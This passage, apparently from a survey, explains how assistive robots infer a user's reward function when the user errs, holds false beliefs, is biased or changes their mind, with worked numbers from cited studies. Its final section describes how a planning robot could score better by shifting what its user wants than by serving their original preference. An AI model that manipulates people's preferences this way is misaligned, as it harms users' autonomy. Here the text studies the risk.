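Jonnavittula and Losey conclude that the robot should underestimate what the person can do. They prove that, if the person always picks their best available movement, a robot that assumes too large a choice set can become certain of the wrong reward function. At worst, too small a set leaves the robot's belief unchanged. In the extreme case, the set contains only the demonstration, which then has probability 1 under every reward function, so the robot learns nothing.

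The robot also can't wait for the person to reveal their choice set, because people try to show good movements. If someone can only tilt the cup or overturn it, and β = 5, there is at most a 29% chance that they will overturn it even once in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm therefore generates alternatives by adding noise to the person's demonstration, or by looking for a similar movement that needs fewer joystick commands or fewer changes of command. The demonstration usually serves the person's aims better than these easier alternatives, so the robot can infer from the difference what the person was trying to do.

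Ten students tested the method with a seven-jointed arm and a two-axis joystick, on three tasks designed so that nobody could demonstrate them properly. In one, moving the arm across the table also tilted the coffee cup. In another, random noise disturbed the arm while the participant stacked a marker. In the third, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle to reach a waste bin, but the participant could not control its rotation. After three to five demonstrations per task, the method inferred more accurate reward weights than standard Bayesian IRL, which tended to copy the spills. It also outperformed a version that generated alternatives only by adding noise, and participants rated it significantly higher than both. The study imposed the same artificial limits on everyone, so it is unclear how well the generated alternatives would match those of a user with a particular disability.

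*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) points out that the options a person chooses between depend partly on what they notice. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without having seen the cheaper ones, and a robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that they like flashy packaging. Similarly, if a user never has a robot arm tilt a cup because they don't know it can, the robot may wrongly infer that they prefer the cup upright.

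Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing grids that contained lava. The robot had to infer how much the person minded lava and long routes. In the table, regret is the reward the robot lost by using the wrong choice set instead of the right one, so a negative number means the error helped.

| Robot's choice set, compared with the person's | Could the person choose the best option in either set? | Mean regret |
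| --- | --- | --- |
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, which suggests that most errors did not change what the robot did. The mean in the last row is high because of a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. These cases happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. The robot then infers the opposite of what the person wants, for example that they like lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest a large choice set because it makes this less likely.

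For a user with limited ability, however, Freedman and colleagues' figures support Jonnavittula and Losey. Such a user often cannot perform the best movement, so assuming too large a choice set corresponds to the fourth row, with a mean regret of 0.228, compared with 0.04 in the first row for a set that is too small. The comparison is only suggestive, because Freedman and colleagues drew most of their choice sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. But both groups' results favour a set that includes options worse than the one the person chose.

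Jonnavittula and Losey prove that too small a set makes the robot less confident than it should be, but in Freedman and colleagues' simulations it made the robot more confident on average. The proof assumes a robot that rules out mistakes by the person, while the simulated robots used the Boltzmann model, which allows for them.

### False beliefs about how the robot moves

Some users push the wrong way because they misjudge how the robot will respond. Someone who wants water and sits facing the arm may think that a push to the right moves the hand to the water, when it moves the hand to the tea. If this person is otherwise as reliable as the robot assumes, they push right 88% of the time. Their first three pushes all go right with a probability of 68%. If that happens, the robot assigns a 99.8% probability to their wanting tea. On this task they behave exactly like a person with β = −2, who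 usually steers to the drink they don't want.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate these beliefs and use them to interpret the person's actions. They start from the usual equation for the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. Standard IRL computes this average from the robot's real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues use the dynamics the person believes in instead. To estimate these beliefs, they observe the person on tasks whose reward functions the robot already knows, and search for the beliefs that make the observed actions most likely.

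The researchers use several tasks because one isn't enough. If the only task is to reach the water, the belief that every push leads straight to the water fits whatever the person does. The researchers can also require that the person expect only effects that some action really has. The mirrored user meets this requirement, because they expect a push to the right to do what a push to the left really does. A few attempts at reaching a known cup on each side would reveal their mistake.

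In a simulated grid, a standard IRL method failed to recover the reward functions of people with false beliefs, but succeeded when given the beliefs Reddy and colleagues had estimated. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together, without any tasks with known rewards, did better than chance but much worse than Reddy and colleagues' method. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument explains the difficulty, because a wrong belief combined with a wrong reward can fit the same actions as the correct pair.

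Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues also used. The players' estimated beliefs matched a slower game than the real one. For each command, the assistant worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant.

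This experiment tested assistance and did not involve inferring a player's reward function. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%. A slower craft is probably easier to land whatever the player believes, so some of the improvement may have little to do with false beliefs.

Calibrating β is a poor substitute for estimating the beliefs. Ghosal and colleagues simulated optimists, who overestimate the probability of outcomes they like:

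P̂(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(τ (r(s, a) + γ V(s′)))

Suppose a movement spills the water half the time, and success is worth 1 more than a spill. With τ = 2, the optimist thinks the movement will succeed 88% of the time. Optimists therefore attempt movements too risky for their own aims, and a robot may conclude that they don't mind spills. In the simulations, robots with a fitted β inferred optimists' rewards no better than robots that assumed β = 1. The best value of β varied considerably between reward functions, so a value fitted on one task did not work well on the next. When optimism or pessimism was extreme, no reward function in the sample reproduced the behaviour well.

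Asking for a different type of feedback does not avoid the problem. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised trial with 211 participants. They taught people how movement worked in a grid world, then changed that understanding with written instructions. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, showed that people's understanding of how movement worked influenced the feedback they gave. This held for all three types of feedback tested (choosing between two paths, correcting a path and switching the robot off) and when the task was made to look different.

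For an assistive arm, the off switch may be the most worrying of the three. Suppose a user stops the arm because they wrongly expect it to hit a glass. A robot that assumes the user understands its movements will infer that they dislike the route, and may avoid a good route from then on.

Reddy and colleagues also assume that the person's beliefs stay the same, which they consider reasonable for users who have had some practice. A new user's beliefs will change. If the mirrored user realises their mistake after ten pushes, the robot's log-odds on tea will already be about 15, and it will take roughly ten more pushes to return the robot to an even belief. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses how to infer the reward function of someone who is still learning to act well. It considers learners whose average shortfall from the best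 fixed strategy shrinks to zero over time, and learners whose behaviour converges to the Boltzmann model. In each setting, it either proves guarantees for particular inference methods or shows that no guarantee is possible.

### Short horizons, inconsistency and risk

Users who understand the controls perfectly may still plan only a short way ahead. Suppose the tea is one step from the hand and worth 1 to the person, while the water is three steps away and worth 3. If the person's discount factor is 0.5 per step, the two extra steps reduce the value of the water to 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so they take the tea. A robot that knows the water is worth 3 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 calculates the reduced value as 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, and concludes that the tea must be worth more than 2.43.

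Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β partly makes up for this kind of short-sightedness. In their simulations, the best β for short-sighted people was nearly the same whatever their reward function, so a fitted β carried over to new tasks. But a robot using the fitted β often did noticeably worse than one that knew the person's real discount factor.

People can also be inconsistent over time. With a constant discount factor, the passage of time alone never reverses a person's choice between two future rewards. Psychologists often use hyperbolic discounting instead, in which a reward r after a delay d has the present value

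r / (1 + k d)

Suppose a user can either watch television or do hand exercises at 3 p.m. Television is worth 6 immediately, and the exercises are worth 10 three hours later. Let k be 1 per hour. At 10 a.m., television is worth 6 / 6 = 1 and exercise is worth 10 / 9 ≈ 1.11, so the user asks the robot to prepare the exercises. At 3 p.m., television is worth 6 and exercise only 10 / 4 = 2.5, so they turn on the television.

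A robot that sees only the afternoon choice will infer that the user values television more than exercise. A robot that sees both choices may infer that the user's preferences changed between them, although the rewards stayed at 6 for television and 10 for exercise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds hyperbolic discounting into reward inference so that the robot can explain such reversals without a change in reward. In this example, if the robot knows that k = 1, it can infer from the morning request that exercise is worth more than 1.5 times as much as television, and from the afternoon choice that it is worth less than 4 times as much.

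The inference can also go wrong when people avoid risk. Suppose a full cup is worth 10 to a user, but has a 30% chance of spilling and being worth nothing. A half-full cup is worth 6 and never spills. The full cup is worth 7 on average, yet many people would choose the half-full one. A robot that assumes people maximise average value will conclude either that the user chose by mistake or that half a cup is worth at least 7 to them.

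*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) reports a study in which people stacked cups with a robot. They could build a stable tower for a guaranteed reward, or an unstable one for a higher reward on average. Most online participants built the stable tower. A robot with the usual noisy-rational model of people wrongly predicted the unstable one, so in the collaborative task it got in the person's way and had to replan. A robot whose model accounted for attitudes to risk correctly predicted the stable tower.

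The logarithm of the KL divergence between predicted and actual choices averaged −8.7 for the risk-aware robot and −1.3 for the noisy-rational one (lower is better). These figures measure how well each robot predicted people's choices, which is not quite the same as inferring what they want.

### Teaching that the robot takes literally, and the reverse

In the paperclip example, a person might give up a little reward to teach the robot. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examine what happens when the robot misjudges whether a person is doing this. A literal person pursues the reward, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will inform the robot. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pragmatic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic.

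In the paper's main example, a robot must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed, given that walking on the pavement is. If the grass is allowed, a literal person walks on either with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with equal probability on "grass allowed" and "grass forbidden", then sees the person walk on the pavement. The literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, gives "grass forbidden" a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. The pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, gives it 1. If the person is in fact literal and the grass is allowed, they will still choose the pavement half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then be certain of the wrong answer. No later evidence can correct this, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

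Milli and Dragan prove that misjudging a literal person is the worse of the two mistakes. Let U be the payoff that person and robot share, H₀ and H₁ the literal and pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ the literal and pragmatic robot. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, and the last holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. The middle inequality requires only that a literal robot does no worse with a pedagogic person than with a literal one.

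The test on real behaviour used demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Two conditions matched the theory's two types of people. In one, participants earned points only for their own moves. In the other, they also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their demonstration.

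As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot with literal people did worse than the literal robot with pedagogic people. With people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one, contrary to the prediction, though the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that only 70% of these people fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, but it still did better than the literal robot, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in other ways.

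Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of the two models predicted people's demonstrations far better, but a robot that used it inferred their rewards no more accurately. In their small example of how this can happen, three people with goal 1 choose actions x, x and y, and six people with goal 2 choose y, y, z, z, z and z. Only y is ambiguous, because people with either goal choose it.

| Model | Goal 1: x, y, z | Goal 2: x, y, z | Belief in goal 2 after y |
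| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |

Model A predicts the nine actions better because it has the correct frequency of z. This doesn't help it infer goals, since z identifies goal 2 under either model. Model B infers the goals better. With equal priors, the product of the probabilities each model gives to the nine people's true goals is 0.125 for A and 0.148 for B. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' bound, which limits the error but doesn't guarantee that every improvement in prediction improves inference.

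*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* makes the case for the pragmatic robot. In its example, a person and a robot each have one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks on the side. Shape B needs one on the side and one on top, in either order. A literal person who wants B therefore places the first block on the side half the time. If the robot starts with a probability b for shape A and sees the person place a block on the side, its belief in A can rise to at most

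2b / (1 + b)

however large β is. If b = 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person starts with the top block instead, the robot also completes B. A person who wants A cannot get it from a literal robot whenever b is below 1/3.

The pragmatic robot expects a person who wants B to make that clear by starting on top, so it takes a block on the side to mean A and completes the right shape. The person loses nothing by teaching this way, because B can start with either block. The paper's guarantee requires that every goal has a distinct signal the person can give without loss, which excludes the paperclip example, where teaching led to a loss of 0.02.

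The pragmatic robot's advantage still depends on the person. If 20% of people want A and 80% want B, the four combinations produce the right shape this often:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot fails when a literal person who wants B happens to start on the side. It produces the right shape more often overall only if more than half of its users are teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* counters that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what the person does, and so gives them more control even when its model is inaccurate. This control could well matter to a user who has time to learn how the robot interprets each placement. The paper supports the claim with proofs and a computed example, whereas Milli and Dragan had data from real people, who did not teach as the model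 predicted.

### When a bias reveals more than optimal behaviour

Some biases can make it easier to infer what a person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared robots that had the correct model of a biased person with robots that had the correct model of a rational one. In all three of their environments, some types and amounts of bias led to better reward inference than rational behaviour did. They also prove that certain biases can be arbitrarily more informative. This is possible because a biased person's choices can differ between reward functions under which a rational person would act the same way.

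Their example is short-sightedness, which the cups can illustrate. As before, the tea is one step away and the water is three steps away and worth 3, but the robot does not know whether the tea is worth 1 or 2. A far-sighted person, who does not discount later rewards, prefers the water in both cases. With β = 2, they take it 98% of the time if the tea is worth 1 and 88% of the time if it is worth 2. For a short-sighted person with a discount factor of 0.7, the water is worth only 1.47 at the moment of choice, so they take it 72% of the time if the tea is worth 1 and 26% of the time if it is worth 2. If the robot knows the discount factor and starts out thinking both values equally likely, seeing one choice reduces its uncertainty about the tea by an average of 0.03 bits for the far-sighted person and 0.16 bits for the short-sighted one.

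Increasing the bias can also make behaviour less informative. With a discount factor of 0.1, the person nearly always takes the tea, and the information falls back to 0.03 bits. Similarly, in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations with this discount factor, nearly all the sampled reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well.

Chan and colleagues consider their result encouraging, because it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them act rationally. But the robot gains only if its model of the bias is right. Suppose the tea is worth 1 and the person's discount factor is 0.7, but the robot assumes they do not discount. The person takes the tea 28% of the time, far more often than the robot expects under either value. On average, each choice adds 0.45 to the log-odds that the tea is worth 2. After ten choices, the robot is typically about 99% sure of the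 wrong value.

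## What goes wrong when the person's preferences change

The users described so far made mistakes, but each wanted the same thing throughout. Real users also change their minds, without prompting from the robot. Someone may set out for the water and decide halfway that they would rather have tea. Over several months, they may come to prefer cooler food. Someone who has never tried a particular drink may need a few cups to find out whether they like it. Their θ may have been the same all along, but an assistance game assumes that the person knows θ from the start.

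Research on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) generally assumes that a person's preferences are fixed, as *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) notes. That paper instead tries to learn how they change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines a person's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art learning method would infer from them in their current state of mind. By this definition, the same method can infer different reward functions for the same person at different times.

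### How a robot locks in to an old goal

In the two-cup example with β = 2, each push adds 2 to the log-odds of the cup it moves towards. Suppose the user makes ten pushes towards the water, which brings the log-odds on water to 20, and then decides to have tea. Each push towards the tea subtracts 2, so the belief returns to even after ten pushes. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot starts helping with the tea on the eleventh. This delay is called lock-in, and it grows with the number of pushes the robot has already seen for the water. After 100 of those, it would take 100 pushes towards the tea to make the robot undecided.

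The cause is the assumption that θ is fixed. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) makes this assumption by giving the user a single intended goal. The order of the pushes then carries no information, so ten pushes left followed by ten pushes right lead to the same belief as twenty that alternate. The robot has to treat either the left pushes or the right pushes as ten slips in a row, which would happen about once in 1.7 billion attempts. Its model excludes the obvious explanation, that the person's goal changed, so it is left with these two, which it considers equally likely.

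### Forgetting old evidence, or expecting a switch

One remedy is to let old evidence fade. Before each update, the robot multiplies its log-odds L by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1:

L_new = λ · L_old ± 2

With λ = 1, this is the ordinary Bayes update. With λ = 0.8, ten pushes for water bring the log-odds to 8.9 instead of 20, and further pushes can't raise them above 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10. When the user switches to tea, the log-odds fall to 5.1, then 2.1, then −0.3, so the robot considers tea more likely after the third push.

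The other remedy is to put the possibility of a switch into the model. Suppose the robot assumes a 5% chance that the user changes goal between one push and the next. If b is its belief in water, then before each push it replaces b with

0.95 b + 0.05 (1 − b)

and applies Bayes' rule as usual. After ten pushes for water, b levels off at 0.992. The chance of a switch lowers this to 0.943, and the first push for tea lowers it to 0.69, which leaves 31% on tea. The second push takes tea to 78%.

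The table also includes Fu and colleagues' cap of 0.95 on the probability of any goal. They introduced it to prevent overconfidence, but in this example it works almost as well as a switching prior.

| Robot's method | Belief in tea after 1 push for tea | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Pushes to pass 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed θ | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 11 |
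| Forgetting factor 0.8 | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Switching prior of 5% | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 3 |
| Belief capped at 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3 |

These settings suit only a particular step length. A switching prior of 5% means that the user keeps a goal for 20 steps on average. That may be reasonable if each step is a separate push, but in a controller that updates 50 times a second, 20 steps last only 0.4 seconds. If the user changes goal about every ten seconds, the prior for that controller should be about 0.2%.

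### Telling a slip from a change of mind

A robot that forgets faster also responds more readily to slips. With λ = 0.5, a single push in the wrong direction brings the robot's belief back to even, however long the user has been steering to the water. With λ = 0.8, this takes about three slips in a row, and with the 5% switching prior it takes two. If the user slips on 12% of pushes, both pushes in any given consecutive pair are slips 1.4% of the time. For the user with the tremor, who slips on 35% of pushes, the figure is 12%. A robot using this user's true β would need four contrary pushes in a row before favouring the other cup.

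No setting can make a single contrary push conclusive. Suppose the robot is certain that the user wanted water a moment ago. The chance that the user has now switched and pushed correctly towards the tea is 0.05 × 0.88 = 4.4%, while the chance that they still want water and have slipped is 0.95 × 0.12 = 11.4%. A slip is therefore about two and a half times as likely as a switch. Only further evidence, such as another push or the answer to a question, can separate the two. If the robot asks "Water or tea?" at this point and the user answers correctly 95% of the time, the answer "tea" raises the robot's belief in tea from 0.31 to 0.90, and "water" lowers it to 0.02.

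The robot's inference can also be unstable. According to *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), when a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and text together) ranks a user's likely intentions, the top candidate often switches back and forth. A robot that acted on every switch would seem to its user to keep changing goals.

### Averaging the old preference with the new

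Evidence gathered across sessions often concerns a quantity, such as how hot a drink should be, and pooling old and new behaviour then causes a different kind of error. Let θ be the user's preferred temperature, and let the reward for a drink at temperature x be −(x − θ)². Under the Boltzmann model, the user's requests follow a bell curve centred on θ, so the best-fitting θ is their average. Suppose the user asks for ten drinks at 60°C and then, when the weather turns hot, ten at 10°C. The robot infers that they prefer drinks at 35°C, a temperature they never asked for.

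The robot may also be very sure of this. With β = 0.02, it expects requests to scatter around θ with a standard deviation of 5°C. After 20 requests, it is 95% confident that θ lies between about 33°C and 37°C, because in this model its confidence depends only on the number of requests, not on how well they fit. If the robot also estimates β from the requests, its estimate of β drops to 0.0008, and it treats a person with two clear preferences as someone who orders drinks almost at random.

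A forgetting factor of 0.8 per drink moves the estimate to 14.9°C, much closer to what the user now wants. But the estimate then rests on the equivalent of about five drinks instead of 20, so it is less precise for a user whose taste never changed. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) applies the same idea to language models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. On simulated data in which the preference changed over 100 time steps, giving less weight to older comparisons worked better than weighting them all equally. The paper also tested a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent comparisons.

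Forgetting helps only if the old preference won't return. Suppose the user has hot tea every morning and iced tea every evening. With a forgetting factor of 0.8, the estimate swings between 38°C after breakfast and 32°C after dinner, which is hardly better than the plain average. This person's preferences are stable once the robot accounts for the time of day. When the robot can't observe the cause of the change, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) suggests modelling a hidden "preference mode", or mood. Each mode has its own fixed reward function, and the robot learns both what the person wants in each mode and how they move between modes.

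### People who are still finding out what they like

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a person who has a fixed reward function but can only discover it by trying things. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines with different odds. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

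1. The person suggests an option, based on what they have tried and how they liked it.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person experiences the result. The robot never sees how much they liked it.

The measure of success is regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time.

Helping someone who already knows what they like is easy by comparison. If such a person suggests the best option more often than any other, the robot can simply choose whatever they have suggested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the total regret then stays below a fixed limit for ever. With two drinks, one worth 1 and the other 0, the limit is

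1 / (√f₁ − √f₂)²

where f₁ and f₂ are the frequencies with which the person suggests the good drink and the bad one. For a person who slips 12% of the time, the robot serves the wrong drink at most 2.8 times on average, however many drinks it serves. For a person who slips 35% of the time, the limit is about 22. No such limit exists for a person who is still learning. Even if the robot could see every reward, regret would keep growing, at best in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

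The same robot can do lasting harm to a person who is still learning what they like. Suppose tea is always worth 0.5 to them. They have never had a smoothie, and each one would be worth 1 with a probability of 70% and 0 otherwise, or 0.7 on average. They always suggest the drink with the best average so far. If they dislike their first smoothie, which has a probability of 30%, its average is 0 and they suggest tea from then on. The robot serves the most frequent suggestion, or the latest if there is a tie, so it serves tea. The person never tries another smoothie, so their opinion never changes and they lose an average of 0.2 per drink. This is also lock-in, but here the person's own belief is stuck, and the robot treats their repeated suggestions as proof of a settled preference.

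Chan and colleagues show that a robot can prevent this if the person suggests the option with the highest average reward so far more often than any other. The robot mostly follows the most frequent suggestion, but it also keeps serving every option, less and less often. The person's averages then approach the true values, and the average regret per round shrinks to zero. The robot helps by making the person retry options and by filtering out the noise in their suggestions, and it doesn't need to see the rewards to do either.

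### Why a better learner can be harder to help

The robot learns about the rewards only from the person's suggestions. A person might suggest the same drink again if they liked the last one and a random other drink if they didn't. This strategy, known as win-stay-lose-shift, is poor for someone acting alone, because a single bad cup makes them abandon their favourite. But the robot can tell from each suggestion whether the person liked the previous drink, so it knows as much as if it could see the rewards. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can do as well as the best possible player of the ordinary bandit.

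A more sensible drinker who has liked nine out of ten cups of tea will suggest tea again whether or not they liked the eleventh. They do better alone, but the robot learns nothing about the eleventh cup. Chan and colleagues give a lower limit on what the suggestions must convey. If the robot is to choose a wrong option with a probability of at most f, the suggestions so far must carry at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

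bits of information about which of the N options is best. For four options and an error rate of 10%, that is 0.8 bits. The limit is loose, since identifying one of four equally likely options with certainty takes 2 bits.

In the experiments, simulated people chose between four options for 50 rounds, and each option gave a reward of either 0 or 1. The researchers trained a neural network to act as the robot for each learning strategy, then measured how much the robot's help increased or reduced the reward.

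| Person's strategy | Change in reward if the robot has the right model | Change if the robot assumes the person already knows what they like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best option so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (each option as often as it seems likely to be the best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (prefers options that may be better than they look) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
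| Gittins index (close to optimal alone) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With help, the regret of win-stay-lose-shift fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the Gittins index achieved alone. The Gittins index did slightly worse with help because the robot was imperfectly trained; a robot that simply obeyed would have lost nothing. Across strategies, regret with assistance tended to be lower when the early suggestions carried more information about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

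For four of the five types of learner, a robot that assumed their preferences were settled was worse than no robot. After it watched learners of three of these types make five choices, its estimate of the rewards was worse than the one it started with. In a variant where the robot could act before the person did, the trained robot first tried options on the person's behalf, then watched what they chose, and then took over, while the robot that assumed settled preferences skipped the first step.

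Modelling the person as a learner may not be enough if the robot's model of how they learn is wrong. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, the learner in the top row of the table benefited only when the robot had exactly the right model, and lost reward under every other model. A robot trained for that learner, however, helped all four of the learners who had room to improve. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) finds that treating the person as a learner is enough for good inference in most cases, even if some details are wrong. The two results are compatible because the 2020 paper varied the parameters of a learning rule, while Chan and colleagues swapped one rule for another.

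All of these learners were short computer programs, and nobody knows which of them, if any, resembles a person trying out an assistive arm. The model also counts only the reward from the options, with no penalty for overruling a suggestion. A user who asked for tea might object to being given a smoothie for the sake of exploration.

### Robots that follow a change of goal within a task

In two shared-autonomy studies from 2026, real people's goals changed during the interaction, but no participants changed their minds of their own accord. In the kitchen study by Fu and colleagues, the goal changed because the task progressed. Once the oven is open, for example, the user may want to put food in it. Fu and colleagues treat shared autonomy as a particle filter, which tracks a changing hidden quantity with a set of weighted guesses, in this case possible goals. A large language model serves as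 the transition model and keeps proposing new goals based on the scene and the goals the user has already completed or rejected. They note that earlier systems are the special case in which the robot lists possible goals only once, at the start.

The system also averages the joystick input over one second before updating its belief, which filters out brief slips but slightly slows its response. It identified what participants wanted better than another system that commits to one guess at a time. Participants complained that the other system "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal." The study did not test whether the system can handle a user who switches goals partway through.

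Chen and colleagues did test this, with participants who switched objects on cue and, in some trials, switched back. The robot compared the user's commands with each goal in two ways. One used the last six commands and was steady but slow to respond to a new goal. The other used only the current direction and was quick but sensitive to noise. A fixed weight balanced the two, so the designer still had to choose between speed and steadiness, as with a forgetting factor. The belief update was the standard one for a fixed goal, with no forgetting and no switching prior.

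Their improvement kept this inference the same but changed what the user could feel. The robot resisted movements away from its best guess of the goal when its confidence was low, and actively pulled towards that guess when its confidence was high. This reduced the disagreement between the person's commands and the robot's, especially in trials where the goal changed, where ordinary assistance had not helped. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it. People seem able to cope with a robot that is slow to follow them as long as they can tell which goal it is currently inferring. However, nine of the twelve had a background in robotics and may have found the arm's resistance easier to interpret than most users would.

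### Robots that follow drift between sessions

Preferences that change over days or weeks are harder to study with real people, and tests so far have relied on simulated people. *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors* (Newman, 2024) argues that researchers often collect preferences outside the task, by asking people what they would want, and so miss changes that arise during the work. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that learns from corrections during the task. The person picks up an object, such as a plate, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person moves it if they disagree.

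The robot keeps a score for each pair of object and location, starting with scores from a large neural network trained on many simulated users. When the person corrects a placement, the robot lowers the score of the location it chose and raises the score of the one the person chose by the same amount. Correct placements leave the scores unchanged, so a long run of them does not accumulate evidence that a later correction has to undo. This makes the method less prone to lock-in than the Bayes update.

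Newman and colleagues tested how their method handles changing preferences by giving each simulated user a new, randomly chosen preference after ten of 20 episodes. Every method they compared got worse after the change, but theirs dropped the least. In the largest environment, with 25 objects and 25 locations, their method then recovered more slowly than a large neural network that kept retraining between episodes. Retraining the network took about 400 million arithmetic operations per update, compared with 1,250 for the simple scores their method uses, so their method may still be more practical on a robot that has to respond without pausing. A complete, random change of preference is a harsher test than gradual drift, in which most of what the robot has learned stays true.

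The agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) stores preferences as short written notes, such as "favourite drink is coffee". It can ask a question before it acts and accept a correction afterwards. In the household part of the test, language models played 40 users with unusual tastes. Halfway through, the researchers swapped each user's profile for one with different preferences. The table shows how often each version of the agent then chose correctly in new situations without further feedback.

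| Version of the agent | Success before the change | Success after the change and a period of relearning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Memory, with questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Memory, with corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Memory, with both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

The agent that could only ask questions ended up doing worse than one with no memory. Once it had a note that seemed to settle the matter, it did not ask, so it did not detect that the note was out of date. In a second test with simulated shoppers, the same agent reached 56.0% after the change, compared with 27.0% without memory, so stale notes do not always do this much harm. The agents that accepted corrections did better in both tests.

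Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent makes at most one mistake per change of preference if the situation is otherwise unambiguous, each correction reveals the right action, and the agent updates its memory after its first error. Over 100 breakfasts with three changes, that would be at most three wrong drinks. Without corrections, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of breakfasts.

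This guarantee assumes that every correction is true. The agent rewrites a note as soon as the user contradicts it, which amounts to a forgetting factor close to zero. That works better for spoken corrections than for joystick pushes because people misspeak less often than they push a joystick the wrong way. But the agent may mistake an exception for a change in preference. In one of the paper's examples, a user named Kate usually drinks Coke but prefers tea when she is sleepy. If the agent replaced its note about Coke with "prefers tea" instead of adding an exception, it would get her next ordinary order wrong.

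## When the robot's help changes what the person wants

The preference changes described so far would have happened without the robot, but its help can also cause them. Someone who gets used to a robot feeding them may stop wanting to feed themselves. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) argues that a robot can have this effect by adapting to its users, because this changes what they do, and people can come to prefer what they already do. A robot that plans ahead may then score better by changing what its user wants than by serving the preference they started with.

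### A model in which the robot can move θ

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, describes this situation with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state. A DR-MDP adds a set of possible values of θ, and its transition rule covers θ as well:

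T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person whose current parameters are θ, leads to state s′ and new parameters θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, which scores every action, including actions taken while the person has a different θ. The same action can therefore be good under the earlier θ and bad under the later one.

Suppose a user wants to feed themselves, but after the robot has fed them, they prefer being fed from then on.

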